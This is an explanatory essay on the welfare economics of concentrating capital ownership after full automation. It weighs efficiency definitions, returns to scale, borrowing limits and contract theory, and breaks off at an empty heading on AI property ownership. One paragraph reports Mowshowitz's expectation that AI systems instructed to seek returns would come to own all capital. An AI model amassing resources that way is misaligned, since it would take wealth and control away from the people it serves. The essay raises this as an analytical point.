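# Does efficiency justify concentrating wealth in the most productive hands after AGI?

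## What do efficiency and productive hands mean?

The efficiency case for concentrated wealth concerns who should own the machines once machines do nearly all productive work. Income then comes mainly from owning robots, data centres and power plants rather than from wages, and people who own none of these live on what others give them. Suppose a few owners can get a tenth more out of each machine than anyone else can. The proposal is to move the machines to those owners because the economy would then produce more. Whether that reason is good enough is a question for welfare economics, which ranks policies by how people fare under them. Economists in that field have argued about a closely related question since the 1930s.

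Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do essentially all the work people do. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho (2026), two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, includes full robotics in the term, which matters because AI without robotics would leave physical work such as nursing and bricklaying to people. Under full automation, the economy no longer needs human labour to produce what people value. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell, sets two conditions for this: machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Capital means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. People might still work under full automation, and their wages might be high.

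The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. Trammell expects it to approach 100 percent once production no longer depends on labour, at which point income would be distributed roughly as wealth is. In the United States, wealth is much more unequally distributed than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and wealth scores 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

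In a January 2026 note for economists, Trammell adds that if investing has economies of scale, so that a large holding earns more per dollar than a small one, then concentrated ownership is efficient: "If we care only about efficiency, we should just centralize capital ownership altogether." The essay itself, however, proposes steep, progressive taxes on capital for anyone who wants to limit inequality, and accepts that they would slow growth. So a person can grant that concentration is efficient and still oppose it, and how odd that position is depends on what "efficient" means.

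### Efficiency

The strictest meaning of efficiency comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who stated the idea in 1906. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, and a state is Pareto efficient if no such improvement is possible. The historian of economics Mark Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, explains that the idea is appealing because it lets an economist judge outcomes without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. But almost no change qualifies as a Pareto improvement. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, gives the example of a rule that forbids a factory owner to dump toxic waste in a lake. The rule is not a Pareto improvement, however poisonous the waste, because it makes the factory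 owner worse off.

Economists therefore use looser standards. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do.

Wealth maximization means choosing the option with the largest total value, measured by willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to get something. Nobody can give up more than they have, so the measure depends on who is already rich.

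A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the well-being of everyone affected. Some add up each person's well-being, and others give extra weight to the people who are worst off.

Choi lists one more meaning, deadweight loss, which is the value lost when a tax or regulation changes what people choose to do. A capital tax is inefficient in this sense because it discourages saving. But when scholars of law and economics call something efficient without saying more, they usually mean that it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody loses.

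Two theorems connect Pareto efficiency to markets. The first is that a perfectly competitive market, in which every firm is too small to influence prices, ends in a Pareto-efficient state, because people trade until no further deal could help one person without hurting another. The second is that a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient state if the government first redistributes what people start with. These transfers must be lump-sum, meaning their size does not depend on anything the payer or recipient does. Together, the theorems suggest that a society can decide who starts with what and leave the rest to trade.

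Blaug lists economies of scale among the exceptions to the first theorem, and the standard proof of the second assumes there are none. Anyone who defends concentrated ownership by pointing to economies of scale therefore can't rely on the first theorem to guarantee that an unaided market will find the right owners. Trammell is consistent on this point and attributes the survival of widespread ownership under economies of scale to a market failure.

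Even where the theorems hold, they do not determine which division of goods to choose. Suppose machines yield 100 units of goods a year for two people, each of whom always prefers more. Every way of splitting all 100 units is Pareto efficient, whether 50–50, 99–1 or 100–0, because one person can gain only if the other loses. Interfluidity's 2014 blog series *Welfare economics* shows all such divisions as one curve, with one man feasting while the other starves at either end.

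If concentrated ownership raises the total from 100 to 110, and the two people could share it as 56 and 54, a defender of concentration may fairly say that the old 50–50 split was inefficient. But if the machines change hands and the actual result is 105 and 5, that is not a Pareto improvement on 50–50, because one person has lost nine tenths of their income. The 105–5 split can still be Pareto efficient. The inefficiency of the equal split shows only that some other outcome, such as 56–54, would have been better for both. Choi, who defends efficiency as a useful concept, accepts that neither the Pareto standard nor the Kaldor-Hicks test identifies a single best policy, and that a further criterion, such as social welfare, is needed to choose among policies.

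### Three things "most productive" can mean

The phrase "productive hands" comes from a world in which owners worked. Under full automation, owners contribute no labour and perhaps no judgement. Trammell expects AI systems to do the investing and everyone with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice. Owners could still differ in how much they hold, what they have access to, and what they want the machines to do, and "most productive" can refer to any of these differences.

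"The most productive hands" usually means those that earn the highest financial return, or produce the most output, from a given stock of capital. Return and output can differ. Trammell notes that a good part of each year's growth comes from young firms that expand very fast, largely by taking customers from established ones. Their investors earn the whole return, while the economy gains only the difference between what the new firm produces and what the old one would have produced. Output is also ambiguous. Blaug separates static efficiency, the most output from given inputs, from dynamic progress, the growth of output over time, and warns that the two can conflict. A patent, for example, creates a monopoly, which is inefficient now, to encourage inventions and their disclosure. A claim that concentration makes an economy more productive could be about this year's output or about its growth,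 and each needs its own evidence.

Under a second meaning, the best owner of a machine is whoever is willing to pay the most for it. This definition is practical because economists can add up bids. In The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, the economist Allan Feldman describes modern economics as resting on two axioms: that utility shows only what a person prefers, not by how much, and that money, unlike utility, can be observed, measured and compared between people. But willingness to pay can depend on who owns the thing at the start. Choi retells an example from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, in which two people are stranded in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Wealth maximization leaves the water with whichever of them had it first, because no sum would persuade that person to part with it.

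The phrase can also mean the most well-being, or the most moral value, per unit of resources. According to Blaug, Alfred Marshall and his followers assumed that an extra pound benefits people less the more they already have, and that people with different incomes have the same capacity for satisfaction. On these assumptions, more equal incomes raise total welfare, which is an argument against concentration. The conclusion is less secure without the second assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes that people with greater needs may require more income than others, which is a reason against strictly equal shares. It also reports the economist John Roemer's result that if a disability means a person gets less from each extra dollar, maximizing expected utility can mean taking money from disabled people and giving it to everyone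 else. Someone who cares about moral value more broadly might want a generous philanthropist to own the machines, which would be a case for concentration that doesn't depend on rates of return.

The three meanings can point to three different people, as an invented example shows. Suppose one robot is available for a year. Ada, who earns $1 million a year, would use it to make goods that bring in $60,000 after all other costs. Ben, who earns $50 million a year and collects rare machines, would pay $100,000 to keep it switched off in a glass case. Cleo has $5,000 a year and cannot wash or dress without help. She would pay $3,000 to have the robot look after her, and nobody else near her needs such care.

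| | What the robot's work would sell for | Willingness to pay | Gain in well-being, as an equivalent rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $60,000 | $60,000 | 6% |
| Ben | $0 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Cleo | $3,000 | $3,000 | 150% |

The last column assumes that well-being follows the logarithm of income, so a given percentage rise does the same good at any level. Cleo would be as content with $2,000 and the robot as with $5,000 and no robot, so the robot is worth as much to her as multiplying her income by two and a half. Another formula would change the figures, but only a strange one would put Ben first. The first two columns differ because Ben wants something that does not count as output. If he had wanted goods the robot could make, Ada could have made them and sold them to him, and the same owner would have ranked first on both output and willingness to pay. The two measures often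 agree in ordinary markets, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

### The argument as premises

Few writers set out the whole case for concentration in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. After full automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.
2. Some owners would get more output than others from the same capital, so total output rises as capital moves to them.
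3. To produce the extra output these people must own the capital; managing it for other owners would not be enough.
4. The extra output is large enough that the winners could compensate everyone who loses and still gain, so the move passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.
5. The verdict is stable: once the machines have moved, the same test would not approve moving them back.
6. Passing the test is enough to justify a change, even if the winners never pay.
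7. Therefore ownership should pass to those who would get the most output from it.

Premise 1 is nearly part of the definition of full automation, at least for income before taxes and transfers. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about how an automated economy would work, and evidence could count against them. Premise 3 is easy to miss because control of an asset (the power to decide how it is used) and a claim on it (the right to what it yields) usually go together, though they can be separated. Premise 5 is a matter of logic and prices. Only premise 6 is a moral claim, and everything before it could be true even if 7 were false.

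Someone who rejects premise 6 can still argue for the conclusion in other ways. The winners might actually compensate the losers. A social welfare function might rank a larger, less equally shared total above a smaller, more equally shared one. Or people who began with equal shares might have agreed to the transfer. Each of these arguments replaces premise 6 with a claim that needs its own defence.

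The argument also requires "productive" to mean the same thing throughout, and it is not obvious that it can. Premise 2 is about output. The test in premise 4 is about what people would pay or accept, and premise 6 is plausible only to the extent that those sums track how well people's lives go. In the single-robot case, premise 2 favours Ada. Taking the robot from her and giving it to Ben would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because he could cover her $60,000 loss and still be ahead, even though output would fall to nothing. Taking the robot from Cleo and giving it to Ben would also pass. By the same formula, $7,500 would make up for her loss. Ben could easily afford that, and the test does not require him to pay it.

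## Why might concentrated ownership raise output after full automation?

The best support for the claim that some owners would get more output than others from the same machines comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality that Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 29 December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating across generations unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. They don't recommend concentrating ownership, and they call a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. But a defender of concentration can use much of their reasoning, since some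 of the forces that concentrate wealth in their account would also make the economy bigger.

### When machines stop needing workers

Today an extra machine is worth less if there is nobody to run it. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which is little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate machines, the return on each machine falls and wages rise, which has limited how far accumulation alone can widen inequality. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

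Once robots can build and run other robots, a shortage of hands no longer holds returns down. Economists represent the extreme case with the AK model:

output = A × K

In the AK model, output is A times K, where K is the amount of capital and A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. A stays the same as K grows, and the model doesn't include labour. Each doubling of capital therefore doubles output. In a standard textbook model with a fixed workforce and a capital share of 30 percent, doubling capital raises output by only about 23 percent.

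In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) derives nearly the same equation from a more detailed model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any task, including physical work, and that computing power grows without limit. If growth depends on every task, machines eventually do some of each, and output becomes A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work. People still earn wages, because their work frees computing power for other uses. But H stays fixed while Q grows, so labour's share of income, H ÷ (Q + H), approaches zero.

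Restrepo puts a person's computing capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. By these figures, eight billion people together still have at least several thousand times the capacity of the machines. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, at which point human work would be a tiny share of the total.

Concentrating ownership can raise output only if the output of each machine, A, depends on who owns it. If A is the same for every owner, moving a thousand machines from a thousand people to one person leaves total output unchanged.

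### Why large owners might earn more

Some costs of investing are fixed. Suppose it costs $100,000 to research whether a private robotics company is worth buying into. That is 10 percent of a $1 million investment and 0.01 percent of a $1 billion one. The economy also saves when one large investor does this research instead of a thousand small investors each repeating it. A large investor can also afford better advice. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's evidence that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that returns rose with endowment size.

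Large investors can also buy assets that small ones can't. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, so the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that would lose value if the firm publicized it. Investors who can afford to investigate such a firm will pay more for it than others will. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality to reduce small investors' access further, because if a few people held nearly all wealth, few companies would pay for a public listing to reach everyone else's "nickels".

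Even public stock is concentrated among the wealthy. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the public stock that households own, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, the next 40 percent hold 6 percent, and the bottom half hold 1 percent. This distribution has a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9, compared with 0.75 for wealth as a whole. Poorer Americans keep much more of their wealth in houses, which don't help produce chips or robots.

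Concentrating ownership could raise output if large owners earn higher returns than small owners. Suppose small owners hold 300 of capital and earn 5 percent a year, while large owners hold 700 and earn 6 percent. Their combined yearly income is 15 + 42 = 57. If the large owners held all 1,000 and still earned 6 percent, combined income would be 60.

The economy gains 3, or about 5 percent. The large owners gain 18, and 15 of that is income the small owners used to receive. But the effect on output builds up over time. If everyone reinvests all their income, after a century the concentrated economy has over a fifth more capital than the divided one. Ownership also becomes more concentrated in the divided economy, where the large owners' share of the capital rises from 70 to 86 percent without any transfers.

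This is roughly what Trammell means when he calls concentration efficient in his January 2026 note. He argues that if deals cost nothing to make and enforce, small owners would want to hand their capital to a few large ones for a proportional share of the profits. In an AK economy without economies of scale, a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, would distort nothing, because it takes the same fraction of spending whenever people spend. With economies of scale, even that tax does some harm by slowing the movement of capital to where it earns most. In the fully centralized economy that he and Patel describe, the state owns everything and shares the income equally, so his remark about centralizing all capital is not an argument for favoring the rich.

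Whether income rises from 57 to 60 also depends on why the large owners earn 6 percent. If they save on research, the saving probably extends to the extra 300. If they earn more because they hold the only available stakes in the best private firms, the extra 300 has to go into whatever the small owners were buying. There it earns 5 percent, or 15, as before, and income stays at 57. Privileged access makes some people richer than others without making them better at using additional capital. And when a young firm profits by taking customers from older firms, its investors' return overstates what the economy gains.

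### Saving, growth and taxes

In an AK economy, each unit of capital produces A units of output a year. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of s × A − δ. Suppose A is 0.5, δ is 10 percent, and people save 40 percent of output. The economy then grows 10 percent a year. If a tax on capital leads people to save 36 percent instead, growth falls to 8 percent, and after fifty years the economy is 40 percent of the size it would otherwise have been. The gap keeps widening for as long as the tax lasts.

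In the textbook economy with a fixed workforce, the same drop in saving would eventually lower output by about 4 percent but would not change the long-run growth rate, which depends on improvements in technology. This is why Trammell and Patel expect capital taxes to be "much more inefficient than today". They add that the government could recover part of the lost saving by subsidizing poorer savers, but that moving money from rich to poor still slows growth if large fortunes grow faster than small ones.

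In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) raises a different problem, which applies while people still work for wages. Suppose savers would rather spend their money than accept less than a certain return after tax. A capital tax then leads them to build fewer machines until the return before tax has risen enough to make up for it. Wages fall because workers have fewer machines to work with. Albrecht notes that international agreement can stop capital from moving abroad to escape the tax but can't make anyone build it. He is describing only who bears the tax itself, though, and workers could still be better off overall if the government paid them the revenue.

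Patient people end up with more of the capital even when everyone earns the same return. Suppose two equally rich families both earn 6 percent, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its income. After a century, the first family has almost 18 times as much as the second, or about 95 percent of their combined wealth. In the past, such accumulation lowered returns and raised wages, and an heir eventually spent the fortune. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, accumulation will no longer raise wages. Trusts that stop heirs from spending, and perhaps much longer lives, could also keep fortunes from being spent.

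Differences in attitudes to risk can concentrate wealth in a similar way. An investor who follows the Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, taking enough risk to grow it quickly but not so much as to go broke. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, the people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

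Giving more capital to patient owners raises the economy's saving rate, and so its growth. Output is higher later because someone consumes less now, unlike in the move from 57 to 60, where the same capital yields more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much people value consuming now, since a person who spends half their income may be getting exactly what they want from it.

### Do returns depend on size?

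Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, compared people's returns on wealth using 12 years of Norwegian tax records. Richer people earned higher returns, and returns differed between individuals even within narrow classes of asset. These findings fit the argument about large owners, but below the richest 5 percent, Fagereng and colleagues attribute most of the link between wealth and returns to lasting differences between individuals. At the top, they attribute it to both those differences and compensation for risk.

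Neither investing skill nor risk-taking is clearly an economy of scale. If some people are better investors, giving them more capital might raise output today, but Trammell and Patel expect individual talent to stop mattering once AI systems do the investing. If rich people earn more because they take more risk, anyone else who took the same risk could expect the same reward. The Norwegian records are good evidence that returns differ, but much weaker evidence that moving capital to large owners would raise total output.

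Trammell now sounds less worried about access to investments. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he said that it is "already not that hard" to buy a slice of the whole economy, and that private firms make up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies that aren't tiny. He guessed that investing would keep getting easier for ordinary people, partly because AI could cut the cost of the disclosures that public companies must make. He also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long.

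If Trammell's guess is right, the efficiency argument weakens as the gap in returns narrows. If the small owners in the example earn 5.9 percent instead of 5, income is 59.7, and concentrating all the capital adds only 0.3. The essay left open whether better financial technology would outweigh the forces that keep firms private, but concluded that the gap would probably not close entirely. The case for concentration depends heavily on how large the gap would be in an automated economy, which nobody has measured.

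### Does labour income disappear?

Albrecht also doubts that the economy would ever reach the AK extreme. He argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital keeps growing without limit. Capital can keep growing only if the return on new capital always exceeds the return savers demand plus depreciation, however much capital there already is. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If capital loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent forever. Otherwise capital stops accumulating, perhaps when its share of income is 70 or 80 percent.

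Restrepo's model doesn't resolve this objection, because he assumes that computing power keeps growing and doesn't ask whether anyone would keep paying for it. Self-copying robots might not clear a 33 percent bar even if they multiply quickly. As Trammell pointed out in Patel's interview, one robot might turn into a hundred within a year while the price of a robot falls almost as fast. Investors care about the total value of the robots they own, which might then grow slowly.

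The argument for concentration can hold despite much of this. If large owners get more from each machine, they do so whether the capital share is 70 percent or 100. But the claim about permanent growth would fail if accumulation eventually stops, because better owners would then raise the level of output without a lasting effect on its growth rate.

People might also keep paying for work because a person does it. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, predicts this for podcasts, art and courtship. He notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent now, and that people still found other things to do. In the June interview, Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They paid much more for a unique print by a human artist than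 for one by AI. When he told bidders that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot, while that of the AI print didn't change. He thinks buyers valued a connection with one artist, but said that economists lack the data to predict how far such preferences extend.

Trammell works out how powerful they could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1:

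satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work each person consumes, and e is about 2.718. People in this example care far more about machine-made goods than human work overall, but each extra unit of those goods adds less than the one before, and prices depend on what the last unit adds. With one unit of human work per person, labour's share of spending is about 52 percent when each person consumes five units of machine-made goods, and about 99 percent when each consumes ten. Machines could do almost all production and generate almost none of the income, because nobody would pay much for more of what they make.

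Trammell doesn't think this will happen. The formula holds the list of goods fixed, but people keep inventing new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, without foreseeing cars and telephones. Original Coca-Cola has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, because other companies responded to its success with many new drinks rather than endless quantities of one rival. Concerts also take time that people could spend on whatever machines offer by then, so even a free concert could lose its audience. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it. The historical examples are suggestive, but each comes from a world where inventing and making new things still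 took people.

This dispute affects the value of extra output as well as wages. If people already have nearly as much as they want of what machines produce, raising machine output from 57 to 60 adds little that anyone wants, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Would people still own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that wealth would concentrate without limit if all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions held. But he objects to the unstated ones, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone keeps respecting property claims, even over galaxies. Thompson also finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still answer to human owners under the property law of 2025.

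The efficiency argument has an awkward implication if AI systems can own property. Mowshowitz expects that, in that case, the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, and those systems would end up with all the capital. Someone who thinks machines should belong to whoever gets the most output from them would have to approve of that result or admit that something besides output matters in deciding who should own them.

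## Must the best users of capital also own it?

In the earlier example, moving 300 units of capital from small owners to large ones raised yearly income from 57 to 60. But the large owners could also produce 60 by managing the 300 units and paying the small owners what the capital earns. The large owners would then control the capital, while the small owners kept their claim on its income. This arrangement is common. For example, a teacher with a pension has a claim on hundreds of companies without controlling any of them.

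If the large owners earn 6 percent on everything they manage, incomes in the example are as follows:

| Arrangement | Small owners | Large owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone manages their own capital | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| The large owners manage it all, and everyone keeps their claims | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| The large owners take over the small owners' capital | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Pooling is a Pareto improvement on separate management, because the small owners gain 3 and the large owners lose nothing. If the large owners charge a fee of 1, both groups gain. After a century in which everyone reinvests all their income, the pooled economy is as large as the fully concentrated one, and the small owners still have 30 percent of the capital, compared with 14 percent if they had managed their own. If the large owners' advantage doesn't extend to extra capital, neither pooling nor transferring ownership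 helps.

People already pool capital in several ways. Banks lend money from millions of savings accounts to private firms, and public companies buy stakes in private ones, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, even if that increases the implicit subsidy from deposit insurance. They also suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

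A footnote to their essay describes an extreme case of separating ownership from use. The state owns the capital, and AI entrepreneurs run it, competing with one another and trying out new products. Each one follows only the prices and facts that matter to its own venture, so the economy needs no central plan. People receive cash and decide what to consume and how to vote, but not what to produce or how. Such an economy could put capital in very productive hands without making anyone rich.

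If arrangements like these work, premise 3 of the argument for concentration, that the best users of capital must own it, is false. But there are serious reasons ownership and good use might go together.

### Limits on borrowing

A talented manager with little money could in principle borrow from people who have money and no talent. Lenders limit this because the borrower might lose the money or run off with it. Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues (2023), in *Use It or Lose It*, built a model of the American economy in which such limits tie good management to ownership:

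capital a person can use ≤ ϑ × that person's own wealth

In Guvenen and colleagues' model, abler people can borrow more relative to their wealth. Someone at the ninetieth percentile of ability can borrow up to 92 percent of her wealth, so with $1 million of her own she can run a business with $1.92 million. Children inherit their parents' fortunes but only a little of their business ability, so some bad managers have a lot of capital and some good ones have hardly any. Guvenen and colleagues calculate that productivity is about 16 percent lower than it would be without such obstacles.

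They explain their remedy with an example of two brothers, Fredo and Michael, who each have $100 million. Fredo earns nothing on his money and Michael earns 20 percent. The government needs $5 million. If it taxes income from capital, Michael pays all of it and ends the year with $115 million, while Fredo still has $100 million. If it taxes wealth at 2.5 percent instead, each brother pays $2.5 million, leaving Michael with $117.5 million and Fredo with $97.5 million. Each year, the wealth tax shifts capital towards the brother who uses it well.

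In the full model, the government replaces a 25 percent tax on capital income with a 1.19 percent tax on wealth, which raises the same revenue. In the long run, output is 9.2 percent higher and wages 8 percent higher. The wealthiest 1 percent's share of wealth rises from 36 to 43 percent, yet the average newborn gains the equivalent of about 7 percent more consumption for life. Guvenen and colleagues conclude that wealth can become more unequal without welfare becoming more unequal, and that it matters more whether productive people hold the wealth. This result strongly supports the case for concentration, although the paper favours taxing wealth.

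Only about two points of the 9.2 percent come from putting capital to more productive use. Most of the rest comes from additional capital, because the reform encourages productive people to save. But Guvenen and colleagues find that the best combination of taxes is a wealth tax of about 3 percent with lower taxes on wages, and there better allocation accounts for most of the benefit. Output rises 6.1 percent with hardly any more capital.

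Subsidizing successful owners directly works less well. If the government can tax or subsidize capital income but can't tax wealth, the best long-run policy in the model is to subsidize capital income at 13.6 percent, and output ends up 15.7 percent higher. But workers pay higher taxes to fund the subsidy, and people consume less for years while the extra capital builds up. When Guvenen and colleagues include those years, the people alive when the subsidy begins lose the equivalent of 6.1 percent of their consumption on average.

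The results don't depend on an especially strict borrowing limit. When Guvenen and colleagues let everyone borrow without limit at an interest rate six points above what savers receive, the best wealth tax still raises welfare by about 4 percent, compared with about 9 percent in the main version. Full automation would change how people without capital benefit. In the model, better use of capital raises wages, so a worker with no savings gains when Michael gets richer. If nobody needs workers, she gains only if someone gives her a share of the extra output.

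### Contracts with gaps

Even a manager with unlimited credit might want to own the assets she uses. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that in 1983 he and Sanford Grossman began to ask why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it. Their answer was that contracts can't cover everything, and the owner of an asset has the right to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't mention. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016), a mine's coal can be treated to suit a particular factory, and the incentive to treat it depends on who owns the mine.

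Suppose a café manager could add 50 to the café's profits by learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, which would take time and effort worth 30 to her. No court could enforce a contract to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, so she and the company whose brand she uses will have to bargain over the 50 afterwards. If the company owns the café, she can't use her knowledge without its agreement. She expects to get half of the 50, which is less than the 30 she would put in, so she doesn't bother. If she owns the café, she could make 40 of the 50 without the company, and they would bargain over only the remaining 10. She expects to get half of that, for a total of 45, so she goes ahead.

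This is a good reason to own things, but in the café it favours the small local owner. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025) proves a general version. If local managers have knowledge that they can't pass on, total output net of costs is higher when they own the assets that go with that knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens his argument, because AI can turn such knowledge into data and process far more of it in one place.

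In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers. Central ownership is better whenever:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters coordinates both managers' assets, and α is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could get without headquarters. If α is one half, central ownership is sure to be better when λ is above 2.5. If α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough. With more managers, the threshold also depends on how many businesses headquarters can track. For ten managers and an α of one half, the threshold is about 3.2 if headquarters can track five businesses and about 1.6 if it can track all ten. Below these thresholds, central ownership may or may not be better.

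Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if machines make every decision. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, for instance, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. They also think contracts between machines would still have gaps, partly because the machines would create new situations for the contracts to cover. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

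Suppose they are right. In their model, central ownership means that one headquarters owns the assets, but millions of people can own the headquarters. One of their examples is Walmart, where central managers rather than store managers decide what each shop stocks. Anyone can buy Walmart shares, and shareholders don't need to know what a shop should stock to receive a dividend. Somebody at headquarters may need a stake in the results, because no contract covers some of the work there. That might justify a generous bonus, but it doesn't require one person to receive most of the company's income.

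The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many assets in 1990. According to an article at VoxEU, they found that one party should own all the assets that depend heavily on one another, because separate owners could threaten to withhold their assets to get better terms. A power plant and the data centre it supplies probably belong together for this reason, but it doesn't follow that one owner should have most of the economy's power plants and data centres. The VoxEU article also notes that being able to shop around is worth more than ownership where contracts cover everything or where either side could easily find another partner.

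### Work and invention

Today, people often work harder and take more risks when they can keep what they make. Founders own large parts of their companies, and a tax that took most of their gains would probably result in fewer companies. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation removes this reason for letting people keep a large share of what they earn, since nobody's hard work or entrepreneurship would be necessary.

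Replacing human entrepreneurs with AI systems would also remove one of the few ways that new people become rich. When founders and early employees get much of the gain from a new firm, it doesn't all go to the families who were already the largest investors. Once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and pass on to their children, the founders' and employees' share goes to the systems' owners, even if they invented nothing.

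The argument about incentives still applies until full automation arrives. If a government announced in advance that it would take the gains of AI companies, it could discourage people from building them. This is a reason to let people keep the rewards of future work, but not a reason to transfer machines to large owners after full automation.

### Land reform in the Philippines

A land reform in the Philippines provides some evidence about what happens when a government spreads ownership and then restricts transfers. The government capped the size of landholdings, assigned the land above the cap to new owners, and banned them from transferring it. *Land Reform and Productivity* (Adamopoulos and Restuccia, 2020) fits a model to data on individual farms from before the reform. The model implies that the reform immediately reduced average farm size by 34 percent and agricultural productivity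 by 17 percent.

They then calculated what would have happened if a market had allocated the land above the ceiling. The effects would have been about a third as large, with productivity falling by around 6 percent. So about two thirds of the damage came from the government choosing who got the land and forbidding them to transfer it. The comparison changes both policies at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ban.

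Even a 6 percent loss of productivity is serious, and it is evidence that spreading ownership can reduce output. But farmers manage their own land, so breaking up a large farm gives some of it to people who farm less well. If the new owners could lease their fields to better farmers, they would still own the land but not control it, and much of the loss might disappear. A ban on selling ownership claims therefore harms production less than a ban on moving the assets. For example, a government could give everyone shares in robot factories and forbid them to sell the shares, while the factories' managers could still move robots to wherever they are most useful.

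### When everyone can hire the same manager

The reasons for combining ownership and control are much weaker if AI does the managing. Fredo earned nothing because he was bad at business. If he can hire the same AI as Michael, he should earn about the same return, so moving his money to Michael would do little for efficiency.

Guvenen and colleagues came close to this case in a version of their model that removed all differences in business ability but kept the profits each firm earns from being the only maker of its product. The best wealth tax then left people 1.4 to 1.7 percent worse off than the existing tax on capital income. In the main version, the gains came from moving capital to better managers, but in this version all managers were equally able. The test was designed to study monopoly profits rather than AI, and the model still has human workers. Still, the result suggests that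 their best argument for letting productive owners accumulate capital would no longer hold if everyone had equal access to good management.

Access might not be perfectly equal. Trammell expects that an automated version of an established trading firm would at first do better than an ordinary investor who spent the same amount on AI, because the firm has private knowledge. He thinks this knowledge would become less relevant over time, just as the Knights Templar, who were large investors in the Middle Ages, would have no special advantage today. Large owners might also be able to afford better advice, but small owners can pool their money to pay for it.

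Pooling depends on trust, which AI could strengthen or weaken. Lenders demand collateral partly because a borrower can steal what they lend. Better monitoring would make theft harder, and Trammell and Patel point out that it may be easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person. Small investors have less reason to fear handing over their savings if a manager can reliably commit to paying out 6 percent, but more reason if nobody can tell what an AI manager will do.

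### Should AI systems own property?

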